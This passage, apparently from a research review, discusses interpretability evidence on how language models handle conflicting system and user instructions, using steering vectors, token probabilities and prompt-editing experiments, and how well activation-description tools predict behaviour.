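Compliance exceeded 65% in six of the eight combinations of pair and assignment but stayed very low in the other two. For the JSON pair, the vector worked when the system prompt asked for plain text but not when it asked for JSON. The vector may simply have pushed the model away from JSON, which requires no information about who asked for what. For the tense pair, it also worked under only one assignment, and the checking program sometimes mistook the future tense for the present.

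For the other two pairs, bulleted versus numbered lists and "Hello" versus "Greetings", the same vector produced high compliance with the system prompt whichever option the prompt specified. A vector that merely favoured "Hello" would have reduced compliance when the system prompt asked for "Greetings", so the model must have drawn on what the system prompt said. I think these two pairs are the study's best evidence that an instruction can still be available to the model when it follows a conflicting one. They don't show that the model had compared both instructions before it started writing, because the vector may have made it draw on the system prompt again during the answer. The evidence also comes from only one model.

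A developer with access to probabilities can look for the same thing without examining the activations. In an invented version of the JSON conflict, the probability that the answer starts with JSON's opening brace is 0.20 with the system instruction and 0.001 without it. Prose is more likely in both cases, so a score based on the most likely answer's format is zero. But the instruction made the opening brace 200 times more likely, so the model registered the instruction and the user's request outweighed it. The internal traces of failed word bans showed a small effect of this kind. If the two probabilities were equal, the model might still have registered the instruction and then fully suppressed it, so only a difference between them is conclusive.

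When a model points out in its answer that two instructions contradict each other, it has registered both. Gemma 3 27B did this in 34.3% of its answers to conflicting instructions, yet putting an instruction in the system prompt changed its compliance by only 2 points. An answer that doesn't mention the conflict is less informative, because across all its answers, including those to prompts where steering later revealed an influence, Llama 3.1 8B commented on the conflict only 5.9% of the time.

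Outside such controlled conflicts, reading activations has not yet replaced experiments on the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour.

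Three tools that translate activations into descriptions or lists of features did not improve these predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited text and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The researchers checked one tool's output for explicit statements that the text caused the behaviour, and found them for 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Training models on the results of such edits did make them better at predicting their own responses to new edits, including the removal of a hint. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens.
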